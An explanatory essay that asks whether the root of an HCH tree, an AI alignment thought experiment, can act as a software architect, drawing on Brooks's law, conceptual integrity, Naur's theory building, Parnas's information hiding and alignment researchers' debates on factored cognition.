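# Brooks's Law, Conceptual Integrity and Whether the Root of HCH Can Be the Architect

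## Brooks's two claims about software teams, and how HCH divides a problem

Brooks's law is the claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Fred Brooks, an American computer scientist, published it in 1975 in a book whose central claim was that a coherent design has to come from one mind or very few. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can hand parts of those parts to further copies. Each copy works only briefly and sees little of the problem. If Brooks was right about design, these copies may not be able to design anything well together unless the person at the top can do the job he gave to a single designer.

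### Why more people can mean more delay

Brooks took over Operating System/360, the software for IBM's new System/360 family of mainframes, in 1964. More than a thousand people worked on it at the peak. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) put the whole effort from 1963 to 1966 at about 5,000 man-years. The system came out late, needed more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and performed poorly until several releases after the first. Brooks left for the University of North Carolina in 1965. He wrote the book partly as a belated reply to Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who had asked him why programming is so hard to manage.

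Brooks starts his reply with the man-month, the unit that managers used for their estimates, which is one person's work for one month. He pointed out that man-months measure a job's cost but not its progress. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task and don't need to talk to each other, as in reaping wheat or picking cotton. Only then can twelve people finish in one month a job that takes three people four months. Some tasks, such as pregnancy, can't be divided at all. Most software work can be divided, but the people doing it must keep talking, so each extra person also adds work.

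In *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1995 summary of the book, Brooks lists three ways that adding people creates more work. Somebody has to divide the work again, which disrupts what is already under way. Somebody has to teach the newcomers the technology, the goals and the plan before they can contribute, and this briefing work grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. More people also have to keep one another informed, and that work can grow much faster.

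How fast depends on who has to talk to whom. If each part of a task needs separate coordination with each other part, and each person has one part, then the number of pairs among n people is

n(n − 1)/2

since each of the n people has n − 1 possible partners, and counting that way takes every pair twice. Three people make 3 pairs, ten make 45, and fifty make 1,225. Going from ten people to fifty multiplies the team by five and the pairs by about 27. (The growth is quadratic. The software writer Martin Fowler (2026), in *Mythical Man Month*, calls it exponential, which would be far worse.) Brooks added that meetings of three or four people to settle things jointly would push the effort higher still.

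The formula n(n − 1)/2 applies only when every part of a task affects every other part. Two programmers whose parts don't affect each other have nothing to coordinate, so their pair isn't counted. Brooks knew this, and in *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month* he says the purpose of organisation is to reduce the necessary communication. But he thought software construction came close to meeting the formula's condition.

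Brooks gave an example in which three people are to finish a twelve-man-month job in four months, but the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. Nine man-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, which leaves only two people doing the planned work, so at least seven man-months remain at the end of that month. Redividing the job among five people also wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing, so Brooks estimated that the five would have substantially more than seven man-months of work left and one month to do it. He concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined.

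The training time alone does not support that conclusion. Five people can do seven man-months of work in 1.4 months, which would finish the job after 4.4 months, while the original three would have needed five months. For the larger team to take just as long, dividing the work again and the longer testing that follows must add about three man-months, and Brooks gave no figure for either. He acknowledged that he was simplifying by beginning the sentence that introduces the law with "Oversimplifying outrageously".

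### Conceptual integrity

Brooks's other claim is about the quality of the result, and it applies even to a team with no deadline. Conceptual integrity means that a design follows one consistent set of ideas throughout. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks called it the most important consideration in system design and argued that a system should leave out even a good feature if it does not fit the rest. His example of a design without it is the typical European cathedral, where later builders "improved" on earlier ones and a Norman transept runs into a Gothic nave. At Reims, by contrast, eight generations of builders gave up some of their own ideas to keep to the original plan.

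Brooks wrote that such a design must come "from one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds". That mind is the architect's, who decides what a system does and how it appears to its users, and who is responsible for its coherence. In an example Brooks borrowed from his colleague Gerrit Blaauw, the architecture of a clock is its face, hands and winding knob, and a child who has learned these can tell the time from a wristwatch or a church tower. The workings inside the case are implementation, which other people can handle.

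Architecture in this sense is slow work. On OS/360, the manager of the architecture group told Brooks that his ten good people would need ten months to write the specifications.

The two claims concern different outcomes, schedule and design, and a project can succeed at either one and fail at the other. A small team, for example, can finish on schedule and still deliver an incoherent design. Both claims rest on much the same evidence, which is what Brooks saw as a manager on a few large projects and heard from colleagues who ran others. In the preface to the book's 1995 edition, he remarked on how few of its propositions research had since proved or disproved.

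### One question on its way down the tree and back

Paul Christiano (2018) defines HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post first published in 2016, by imagining a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine to help him. Consulting the machine is therefore the same as consulting a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on.

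The copies of Hugh form a tree, in which each node is one copy working on one question. The top node, called the root, receives the original question and gives the final answer.

Readers of the post noticed that the tree might never produce an answer. If Hugh always passes the question along unchanged, the chain of Hughs never ends and none of them does any work. Christiano agreed that when the chain is endless, the definition doesn't determine a single answer, even once Hugh is specified. The result therefore depends heavily on how Hugh uses the machine. A commenter named Vaniver described a policy that should terminate, in which Hugh answers the question if he can and, if it is too complicated, splits it into smaller questions and consults the machine on each.

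Vaniver's example is a mathematical conjecture. The root thinks he cannot prove it directly, but could if he had three lemmas, A, B and C (a lemma is a smaller result used as a step in a larger proof). He asks for each of them separately. The copy who receives A is stuck in the same way and asks for Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who receives Aa sees how to prove it and sends back the proof. The copy working on A reads the answers he receives, which may include proofs, disproofs and admissions of failure, and either writes a conclusion about A or sends out further questions. The root then does the same with the answers about A, B and C.

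In this scheme, messages pass only between the node that asks a question and the node that answers it. The copy who proves Aa does not need to know which conjecture it is for, and has no contact with the copies working under B. Vaniver noted that this can waste work, because the tree could prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches without any node being aware of the repetition.

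Repeated work only wastes effort, which doesn't matter in a thought experiment. Mathematics is also easy to divide for another reason. Once somebody has stated lemma A precisely, it is true or false regardless of how anyone proves lemma B, and any correct proof will do. The parts of a design often depend on each other. Suppose one branch of the tree decides how the users of a computer system will name their files, while another decides how they will search for them. The two answers can be useless together even if each is excellent on its own. This kind of dependency, where a choice in one part constrains the choice in another, is called coupling. Coupling is why the pairs in Brooks's formula have to coordinate.

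### How little each node can take in

Christiano's definition sets no limit on how long Hugh may think, but discussions of HCH do, and the limit is always short. Rafael Harth, commenting under the same post, treats HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the person and the time t each copy has, and suggests an hour for t. Another commenter, cousin_it, proposes a day. The research organisation Ought, which has studied how to build large pieces of reasoning from small human contributions, gives each worker 15 minutes in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A node's bounded context is this limit on how much it can read, think and write before it must answer.

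The clock stops while a node waits for replies. Ought explains that if subordinate questions took up real time, the whole tree would have to finish within the root's 15 minutes, and there would be no point in delegating. So the root's day consists only of its own reading and thinking, however much work the nodes below it do.

cousin_it proposed a setup with ten levels, ten questions per node and one day for each person. Counting the root as the first level, that comes to about 1.1 billion nodes and some three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that such a tree could do something roughly like starting from people who know no calculus and arriving at general relativity, at least if nodes could also use pointers. He added that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not even enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like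 for somebody inside the tree, depending on the level. Nobody in the thread answered. It is a good question, because each person has only one day, and every insight has to be one that somebody can reach in that time.

How much a node can achieve in its day depends on what kinds of message it can send. In weak HCH, nodes exchange only questions and answers, as in the lemma example, and a copy takes no further part once it has answered. Strong HCH adds follow-up messages, so a node can ask a copy it has already consulted what a phrase in the answer meant. It also adds pointers, references that let a node pass on data, or another node, without reading the contents. Christiano's guess about general relativity relied on pointers, so it does not cover weak HCH.

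### Why anyone cares what such a tree can do

Christiano offered HCH as the best way he then knew to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, roughly what a person would conclude given far more thought than a lifetime allows. The definition gives AI developers a target, and nobody intends to carry it out literally by hiring a billion copies of Hugh. One version in the post trains a system to predict what a person would say after consulting that same system, and another trains a system to give answers that the person, after consulting it, rates highly. The hope is for an AI as capable as the underlying training method permits, whose answers still reflect the person's judgment. Christiano did not claim to know that this would work. His intuition was that the version trained on ratings could probably match the underlying method's abilities, and that the version trained on prediction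 probably could not.

HCH depends on an assumption called factored cognition, which is that people can solve a thinking task by splitting it into small parts, each of which somebody can solve without knowing the whole. Harth wrote that whether any person's tree reaches superhuman performance with an hour per node depends on some version of this hypothesis. Ought worried that each worker could act sensibly on what they see, with no individual step looking like a mistake, and the result could still be wrong without anyone noticing, because nobody sees the big picture. Ought also observed that in any scheme with this structure, an error by the person at the top makes the overall answer wrong, however good the work below.

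In Brooks's small example, a newcomer to a three-person project needs a month of training before being any use, and his architects wanted ten months to write the specifications for one operating system. The root of an HCH tree starts with no background on the problem and has at most a day. Unlike any software manager, though, the root delegates to copies of itself, which share its taste and habits of thought. That makes them the best candidates for Brooks's "agreeing resonant minds". But their agreement comes from what they share before they study the problem, and each then studies a different part of it.

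Can the root be the architect? One answer is no, because a coherent design needs somebody who has absorbed all of it, and nobody can do that in a day. Another is yes, because the root can settle the few ideas that govern the design and leave the details to the nodes below, calling on them when a detail matters. A third is that the tree doesn't need an architect, because coherence can come from the way the nodes divide, check and combine their work, even if no node understands the result.

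## The view that one person must understand the whole design

*The Mythical Man-Month* predates HCH, but its third and fourth chapters contain most of the case against making the root an architect. Later critics of factored cognition added reasons to think the problem is worse than Brooks described.

### From ease of use to one mind

In Brooks's view, system software exists to make a computer easy to use. It offers ready-made facilities, but these give users more to learn. He estimated that the external description of a programming system is ten to twenty times as long as that of the computer alone. Users gain only if they save more time in telling the machine what to do than they lose in learning, remembering and searching manuals. Brooks therefore judged a design by its ratio of function to conceptual complexity, or how much the system can do relative to how much its users have to understand.

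Few designers in his day aimed at that ratio. The builders of OS/360 thought it was the finest operating system ever because it had the most functions, while the builders of a time-sharing system for the PDP-10, a smaller computer, were just as proud of how few concepts theirs had. Brooks thought each group had aimed at only half of the goal. A small number of concepts is not enough, because users may have to combine them in strange ways to get ordinary things done. He made this complaint about the programming languages TRAC and Algol 68, whose users had to learn many idioms on top of the rules.

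Brooks wanted every part of a system to use the same techniques of syntax and similar notions of meaning, and to strike the same balance between competing aims, so that the system would be straightforward as well as simple. Someone who has learned one part can then guess how the next one works.

From there he concludes directly that the design must come from one mind or a few that agree. He offers little argument beyond his own experience, but his reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Hundreds of people can use the same syntax by following a rulebook, but the rulebook won't cover how to weigh speed against convenience in a case its writer didn't foresee, and two competent people will often weigh them differently. Even if each choice is sensible, users will find that the system behaves differently in different places.

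The architect also has to turn down good ideas that don't fit the design, and Brooks expected implementers and users to have many. If many important ideas didn't fit, Brooks would scrap the system and start again from different concepts. An architect who knows only part of the design can recognize a good idea but can't tell whether it fits the rest.

### Ten architects or 150 programmers

Brooks had tried the alternative on OS/360. He recalled meeting two of his managers one night to decide who should write the external specifications, the full description of what users would see. The manager of architecture wanted his ten people to write them, but they needed ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The other manager had 150 people building the control program, the core of the operating system. He said that they could write good, practical specifications on time, with the architects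 coordinating, and that if the architects did the writing, his people would have nothing to do for ten months. The manager of architecture replied that the larger group would also be three months late and that its specifications would be much worse.

Brooks had the larger group write the specifications, which were three months late and much worse. The design's lack of unity also made the system far more costly to build and change, and Brooks estimated that it added a year to the debugging.

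Both plans come to ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The ten architects would have used 100 man-months to write the specifications. The 150 programmers had up to 1,500 man-months available and finished no sooner.

Nobody ran the other plan, so the ten months for the architects is a manager's forecast, and the extra year is Brooks's guess at how much time his mistake added. The control program manager's plan already had a small group of good architects coordinating the work, which gives some reason to doubt that the root can keep a design coherent by coordinating what other nodes write. But the plan Brooks wished he had chosen had ten authors, so he wasn't asking for literally one mind. He had also seen a small architecture group work very well on two hardware projects, IBM's Stretch computer and the System/360 machines.

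### The surgical team

If only a few people may design a large system, it can take them a very long time to build it. Brooks worked this out for the 5,000 man-years of OS/360. He imagined a team of ten excellent programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and generously allowed them another factor of seven because a small team spends less time communicating. They would need

5,000 / (10 × 7 × 7) ≈ 10 years

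by which time the product might well be obsolete.

Brooks's solution was a proposal by Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, to organise programmers like a surgical team, in which one person cuts and everybody else helps. The surgeon writes the specifications and designs, codes, tests and documents the program. A copilot knows all of the code, argues with the surgeon about the design and could take over in an emergency, but the surgeon can ignore the copilot's advice. Eight others support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the program records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language.

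Brooks compared the surgeon and copilot with an ordinary pair of programmers, who each design half of the program and have to negotiate wherever the halves meet. The surgeon and copilot both know the whole design, and the surgeon settles any disagreement alone. Ten people work on the program, but it is the product of one mind, or at most two. Brooks knew of one small trial of the idea, which had gone extremely well.

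A team of ten can't build an operating system quickly, so Brooks proposed dividing two hundred people into twenty surgical teams, where only the twenty surgeons would have to coordinate their designs. He thought a system architect would still have to design the whole system from the top down, because twenty coherent pieces wouldn't add up to a coherent system by themselves. He thought one person could manage this only by keeping strictly to architecture and leaving the implementation to the surgeons.

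HCH has an unlimited supply of assistants, so it could fill the eight supporting roles in Mills's team many times over, but it has nobody who could be the surgeon. Those assistants save time for a surgeon who stays with one program until it is finished, whereas the root has at most a day, however much help it gets. Brooks also wanted the surgeon to have ten years of experience, which is less of an obstacle because the person HCH copies may already have it.

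### Why the architect cannot just write it all down

Having each node write down what it has learned may not be enough for the next one to carry on from there. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main thing programmers produce is their own understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program text and documentation are by-products. He called this understanding a theory, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

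According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory can do three things that someone with only the documents can't. The programmer can explain which part of the world each piece of the program corresponds to, and why each piece is the way it is. Most important for design, the programmer can respond well to a request for a change. There are usually many correct ways to make a change, but some extend the design naturally and others are patches. To tell them apart, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought that people recognise such similarities the way they recognise faces or tunes, and that nobody can turn this ability into rules.

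His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the full program text with annotations, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed adding the new features with patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. These proposals ignored facilities that were built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in the documentation. The members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

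Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that a mass of shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur's other example is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The manufacturer's programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting when it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the manufacturer, but they regularly got into difficulties because they misunderstood the documentation. The manufacturer's programmers resolved these difficulties easily.

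Naur concluded from such cases that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it. Newcomers can acquire the theory by working closely with people who have it. He held that nobody can rebuild it from documents alone, and he advised a new team to throw away the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

If Naur is right, HCH has a serious problem. Every node starts as a newcomer with only text to work from and, at least in weak HCH, loses whatever theory it forms once it has answered. The root also can't get the theory in pieces from the nodes below, because a theory, as Naur describes it, has no natural division into parts.

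Naur's compiler story, however, is less damaging to HCH than the conclusion he drew from it. Group B finished its compiler thanks to group A's advice, and the follow-up messages of strong HCH allow something similar. Acquiring the theory is slow, but using it to review other people's work can be very quick, as group A's members needed only moments to judge a proposal. But nobody in HCH has spent long enough on a design to play the part of group A. Naur, unlike Brooks, also spoke of a team having the theory, so his examples don't show that one person must hold it all.

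Naur also relied on a few cases that he had seen or heard about from people involved, and some recent writers disagree with him. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, claims the opposite. AI coding agents remember nothing between sessions, so the theory of a program has to be kept outside them, and Monperrus argues that it belongs mainly in the code. An HCH node is in a very similar situation. But needing the theory to be in the code doesn't show that enough of it can be. Monperrus studied 29,260 records of agents working for a single developer and measured, among other things, how much of the code they kept recorded something they had learned by running programs, and whether it was still true months later. These measurements don't address Naur's question, which was whether a newcomer can extend a design in keeping with its original ideas. Monperrus also accepts that a computer cannot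 execute the reasons behind a choice, so they have to go into comments, which no test can check.

*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) builds on literate programming, the practice of writing a program as an explanation for human readers, and on the view that well-written natural language conveys a program's theory very well. If that view is right, it would help HCH more than anything in Monperrus's argument, because nodes communicate in natural language. Group B, however, had extensive written explanation and still missed the point of the design, so a defender of prose would have to say that group A had explained it badly.

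### When the division itself is the mistake

Brooks let the architect ignore the implementation, but Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who had worked on many engineering teams, thinks that designers often can't. He grants that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could alone, but in his experience they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until each understands much of what the others do. They need to because abstractions leak. An abstraction is a simplified description that lets people use a part without knowing how it works inside, and it leaks when the inner workings turn out to matter.

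In his last engineering job, Byrnes would often sketch a project's algorithms, calculate how much signal power it would gain and lose, read the data sheets for lasers and programmable chips, and work out what the users needed. He wasn't the best person for each of these tasks, but he did them all because the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once somebody notices that the users' requirements differ slightly from what everyone had assumed. He thinks this kind of design is very hard unless one person has all the relevant knowledge.

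Suppose the root of an HCH tree assigns the laser to one node and the algorithm to another. The laser node reports that every laser meeting its specification is too expensive. The root could then ask whether a different algorithm would work with a cheaper laser, but it has to think of that question while knowing little about either lasers or the algorithm. The node that worked on the algorithm might have seen the solution at once, but nobody told it about the problem.

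Byrnes made this point in an earlier discussion of factored cognition. He pictures a person's understanding as many small routines that are mostly idle, each becoming active when it is relevant. People in a meeting similarly listen quietly until somebody proposes an idea that they tried last week without success. Under factored cognition, he says, it is as if each person came to the meeting, presented a report and left. Strong HCH helps only a little, because although the root can call somebody back into the room, that person can't hear the discussion while outside. Rafael Harth, who was then writing a series of posts on factored cognition, had reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning, but replied that the problem was not necessarily unsolvable.

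Byrnes also considers a manager who replaces the ten engineers with a hundred people who each spend a tenth of the time. The total labour is the same, but he expects the project to collapse because nobody would understand the task well enough to do it. A newcomer or a fresh node needs briefing time to learn the task before it can contribute. Byrnes gives no figures, but if briefing takes five days per person, ten people with 100 days each have 950 of their 1,000 days left for the work itself. A hundred people with ten days each have 500 left, and two hundred people with five days each have none. Losing half the labour would be a disaster for a company, but it wouldn't matter in HCH, which can always add more nodes. Adding nodes stops helping when briefing takes up all of each node's time.

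Byrnes described his engineering work in a comment on an August 2022 post by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. In the post, Wentworth argues against HCH, which he calls an infinite bureaucracy, and other plans for solving problems by dividing them up. One of his examples is a product designer at a technology start-up who knows what the product should do but little about programming, and who works with an engineer who programs well but doesn't understand what the designer wants. Wentworth had seen this at first hand, and he reports that a designer who is also a fluent programmer and knows the code does far better. He makes the same point about a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together. People have had centuries, and strong financial reasons, to make such a pair as good as one person who knows both fields, and he thinks they still have no general way of doing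 it.

Wentworth presents the post as a deliberately one-sided rant and warns that his considered opinions are usually kinder. His examples also somewhat exaggerate the difficulty for HCH, because the designer and the engineer have different training and may not even share a vocabulary, while two copies of Hugh have the same training and vocabulary. Still, if one copy spends the day on the code and another spends it on what users want, by evening each will know things that the other would need hours to learn.

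In the discussion that followed, Wentworth agreed that some problems divide well, and gave production lines and competitive markets as examples. He said he would be much more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world. He also cited Ought's experiment in which people worked on a problem in relay, a few minutes each. He objected that a plan for aligning AI by dividing problems has to divide nearly all of them, at every level, and that a single problem people can't divide is enough to spoil the result. This is slightly overstated, because an indivisible problem does no harm if one node can solve it within its day.

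### Researchers who do not stack

In February 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment research organisation, made a related complaint that alignment researchers with their own vision don't "stack". He meant that four times as many of them couldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He said each new one sets off in a new direction, and he saw no way in which Eliezer Yudkowsky's work and Paul Christiano's, for instance, sped each other up. He guessed that one such researcher might go about twice as fast with research partners and good support. He had tried several ways to get people who could lead research to lead it in the same direction, and had failed.

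Soares illustrated the worry with what he called a crappy toy model. If every researcher's vision would succeed after exactly 30 years of study, the answer arrives 30 years after the first of them began, however many others join. A reader replied that the fixed 30 years does all the work here. Suppose that the time each path takes is random and follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years. The first of n independent researchers then finishes after 30/n years on average, and ten researchers need only three years, exactly as if they had stacked. But an exponential distribution allows somebody to succeed on the first afternoon. If each path takes at least 20 years plus a random time that averages ten, the first success comes after

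20 + 10/n years

on average, which never falls below 20. Whether more people help therefore depends on how much of the work one person has to do in sequence.

Other readers thought the field's habits were partly to blame. One pointed out that academic researchers must build on earlier work to publish, whereas the online forums where many alignment researchers write reward people for inventing their own terms.

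Soares blames the lack of stacking largely on people's different intuitions. That explanation hardly applies to HCH, where every node is the same person, but the need for long, unbroken study by one person does apply. His description of a visionary who goes twice as fast with good support also sounds a lot like Mills's surgeon, and he based it on watching scientists rather than programmers.

### Knowing the whole, and having the time to learn it

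The case against the root as architect holds only if somebody has to know the whole design and learning it takes longer than any node has. If a design is small enough to learn in an afternoon, the root can be an architect in the ordinary sense. The time needed to learn the whole design also doesn't matter if nobody has to know all of it.

For large systems, the claim about time is hard to dispute. Naur's monitoring system had about 200,000 lines. A root that read one line per second for 24 hours, without pausing to sleep or think, would read 86,400 of them. Designing a new system requires less reading at the start, but Brooks's architects wanted ten months for the specifications alone. A root copied from an expert has the expert's general experience from the start and lacks only knowledge particular to this design.

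Anyone who defines a version of HCH can choose a time limit longer than a day. With ten months per node, the root would have as long as Brooks's architects asked for. But such a tree would be a weak test of factored cognition, because a single node could do a large share of the design by itself.

It is less clear that one person has to know the whole design, partly because the people who argue for this mean different things by "the whole". The surgeon in Mills's team knows every line of code, but only in one segment of the system. Brooks's system architect is responsible for the entire system, but only as its users see it, and should leave the implementation to others. The users' view of a large system may still be too much for the root to learn in a day, but it is far less than all of the code, and its governing ideas may be less still. Byrnes's engineers couldn't leave the implementation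 to others, because the best answer to a question about one component was so often to change another component or the requirements. How much the root has to know depends on how often that happens.

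## The view that the root can be the architect without knowing the details

Brooks wanted his architect to leave the implementation to other people, so one can argue that the root of HCH could be the architect without knowing the details. On this view, the root decides the few ideas that govern what users see, passes them down the tree along with the rest of the work, and steps in only when two branches disagree.

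This view has to be pieced together from writing on two subjects. Brooks and David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Carnegie-Mellon University, wrote in the 1970s about teams of programmers. Christiano and Ought wrote about HCH and the devices it could use, but not about software architects. Brooks, at least, might not have accepted the combination.

### What Brooks's architect leaves to others

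Brooks uses "architecture" to mean only what users deal with, which for a computer is everything in the programming manual. IBM's System/360 had a single architecture, but engineers implemented it quite differently in each of about nine models.

When architecture is separated from implementation, a few people decide how the whole system looks to users, and the other programmers decide only how it works. Otherwise, each of 150 programmers decides both for one part of the system. Brooks reported that systems designed this way took less time to put together and test. He also denied that the separation leaves implementers with dull work. A group at Cornell that built a compiler for the language PL/I chose to implement the language unchanged, because debates about improving it would have taken all their effort.

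Implementers can also start early. Brooks thought they needed only a rough idea of what the system would do, firm limits on memory and running time, and the details of the machine it would run on. A root could write that much in a few minutes.

Brooks's architect still needs some technical knowledge. For every feature in the specification, the architect must be ready to suggest a way to build it, and must accept any other way that works just as well. If the builders' estimate is too high, the architect can cut the feature or propose a cheaper method. A root that knows nothing about the implementation would have to ask another node for one.

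Brooks's chapter on organisation is harder to reconcile with this view. There the architect, or technical director, conceives the design, identifies its parts, specifies how it looks from outside and sketches its internal structure. On a larger project this is a full-time job or more, and Brooks thought the director could not delegate it without compromising conceptual integrity. He gave the task of dividing the work and finding resources to a separate producer. The root of an HCH tree has to do both jobs, which Brooks thought one person could readily do only in a team of perhaps three to six programmers.

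### The manual and the telephone

Brooks asked how ten architects could keep a system coherent while a thousand people built it. His main tool was the manual, which describes everything the user sees and leaves out everything else. He especially admired Gerrit Blaauw's appendix to the System/360 manual, which listed what the architecture deliberately left unspecified so that two models could behave differently. A root could do the same with little effort by telling the nodes below it which questions it has left to them.

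About ten people contributed ideas to the System/360 manual, but only Blaauw and Andris Padegs wrote it. Writing a definition requires many small decisions, such as how each operation sets the condition code, a marker that later instructions can test. Few of these decisions deserve debate, but Brooks insisted that they all be consistent.

A root with 15 minutes can write the first page of such a manual and must leave the rest to its copies. As copies of one person, they are more likely to agree on small decisions than ten different engineers are, but they can't look up what they decided last time, as Blaauw and Padegs could. Suppose two copies of Hugh must each decide what time on the last day a three-week library loan ends. Closing time or midnight would work if both copies chose it, but the copy who has been thinking about opening hours may choose closing time while the one who has been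 thinking about computers chooses midnight.

Brooks called the manual necessary but not sufficient. The architects also met for half a day every week with representatives of the builders and the market planners, and the chief architect decided whatever the group couldn't agree on. Once a year they spent about two weeks settling some 200 leftover issues, most of them minor. Between meetings, a puzzled builder was supposed to telephone the responsible architect instead of guessing. The architect logged each question and answer, and everyone received the combined logs weekly.

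Brooks said the weekly meetings worked partly because the same people came for months, so nobody needed briefing. HCH has no group like that, and its root has only 15 minutes, which is too short for even one half-day meeting.

### Hiding one decision in each module

A good division of the work can remove much of the need to talk. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) defines a module as a responsibility that somebody takes on, and proposes that each module hide one design decision from all the others. People working on other modules then need to know only its interface, which describes what the module can do and what it returns.

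His example is a program that makes a KWIC ("key word in context") index. This is an alphabetical list in which every line of a text appears once for each of its words, rotated to put that word first. The line "Passing the Word" also appears as "the Word Passing" and "Word Passing the", so a reader can find it under any of the three words.

The usual way to divide this program follows the order of the steps. One module reads the lines into memory, the next makes the rotations, a third sorts them, a fourth prints them, and a fifth runs the others in turn. Each step uses tables that earlier steps left in memory, so everybody working on the program has to know the format of those tables. If somebody later decides not to keep all the lines in memory at once, every module has to change.

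In the division Parnas preferred, one module stores the lines and hides how it stores them. The other modules call its functions to get, say, the third character of the second word of line five, so a change in storage affects only that module. The interfaces in the first division are complicated table formats that the groups have to work out together. In the second, they are mostly function names and the kinds of values that go in and out, so people can agree on them much more easily and begin separate work much earlier. The finished program could be identical either way, because Parnas was comparing ways to divide the labour.

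He advised first listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and then designing each module to hide one of them. This is very close to what HCH needs, because its tasks have to be "mostly independent", in the words of Ought's *Factored Cognition*, and work on a module that hides its decision well meets that requirement.

Parnas had only modest evidence. The index program was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two, and he had used the second division successfully in undergraduate projects. His other example was a translator for a small formal language, where the same division worked for a compiler and for several kinds of interpreter. He did not measure working times, and he called it his subjective judgment that people could understand the second version of the index one module at a time.

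Parnas also found a mistake in his own interface. It specified that the module that makes the rotations would deliver them in a particular order, which other modules didn't need. That requirement ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start. If Parnas could reveal too much in the interface of a program this small, a root working on a large system for 15 minutes probably will too.

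### Brooks changes his mind

In 1975 Brooks rejected the idea. Parnas's plan depended on perfect interfaces, and Brooks called that dependence "a recipe for disaster". He argued that a good information system should expose mistakes in the interfaces and help people correct them. On OS/360, every programmer had a personal copy of the project workbook, which contained all the specifications, standards and memoranda. Within six months it was about five feet thick, and about 150 pages had to be replaced each day. Brooks moved it to microfiche but still wanted everyone to see everything.

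In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) wrote that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong". He had come to think that information hiding was the only way to raise the level of software design. He kept part of his old objection, that programmers who can't see behind an interface may not understand exactly what it does and so write bugs. But a system built on information hiding adapts better to change.

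This concession removes one argument against HCH. No node could read a five-foot workbook, or even a day's changes to it, and Brooks now agreed that programmers work better when they don't have to read it.

Information hiding does not remove the need for an architect. In the 1995 edition of his book, as quoted by the website Softpanorama, Brooks was "more convinced than ever" of the importance of conceptual integrity, and called having a system architect the most important single step towards it. This is compatible with information hiding because a module can hide its decisions from other programmers but not always from users. Readers of a KWIC index don't notice how the program stores its lines, but library borrowers notice how long they can keep a book, and they deal with every part of the lending system, whoever designed it. The root can therefore ignore how lines are stored, but somebody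 still has to make the rules that users see fit together.

Another observation in the same essay is less favorable to HCH. Brooks had seen perhaps half a dozen attempts to move a project from one laboratory to another, and none succeeded. Each time the new team in effect started again, although it had good documentation, some well-advanced designs and some people from the old team. Brooks blamed the loss of the old team's cohesion. Naur would have said that the new team lacked the theory. On either explanation, a half-finished design on paper is less useful to the people who take it over than it seems, and nodes in HCH constantly take over written work.

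### Pointers, follow-up messages and budgets

Ought's taxonomy, mostly a review of Christiano's work, describes devices that could serve some of the purposes of Brooks's manual and telephone. The simplest is the pointer. A node writing a question can put square brackets around part of it, and the node that receives the question sees only a label there, such as #1. It can open the label and read the text, or pass the label on unread. In Ought's example, a node is asked to summarise a book, and opening the pointer gives the first sentence and another pointer to the rest. Without pointers, a tree couldn't sort a list of a million items, because nobody could hand the list to the first node.

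An architect can use pointers to send the same words to everyone. If each node had to restate the root's principles for the node below, the fifth node down would receive a version that had been paraphrased several times. Brooks recommended a similar technique called direct incorporation, in which the architect writes a shared definition once and every program copies it in automatically.

When a node answers, the asker also receives a pointer to that node as it was just after answering, and can use it to send follow-up messages. In Ought's example, the first question is about the size of a football field, and the follow-up is "What about a soccer field?" A node can also pass these pointers on, so it can ask a third node to have two earlier ones debate a question and return a list of their arguments.

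Each message, however, creates a new version of the node that receives it and leaves the old version unchanged. Suppose the root appoints one node to explain its principles and gives every branch a pointer to it. If two branches ask it what a principle means, they will be talking to separate versions, and neither version will know what the other was asked or how it replied. Brooks's telephone log prevented this by sending every answer to everyone. With separate versions, a ruling given to one branch can reach another only through a node above both. Ought keeps the versions apart because a node that could change things far away in the tree would no longer have the single job of giving the most helpful answer to whoever asked.

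Budgets matter in any runnable version of HCH, since only the ideal version has unlimited nodes. Each node starts with a limited number of calls. When it asks a question, it sets the maximum number of calls that answering may use, and afterwards it deducts only the calls the branch used. The root therefore has to guess early which parts of a design will be hard.

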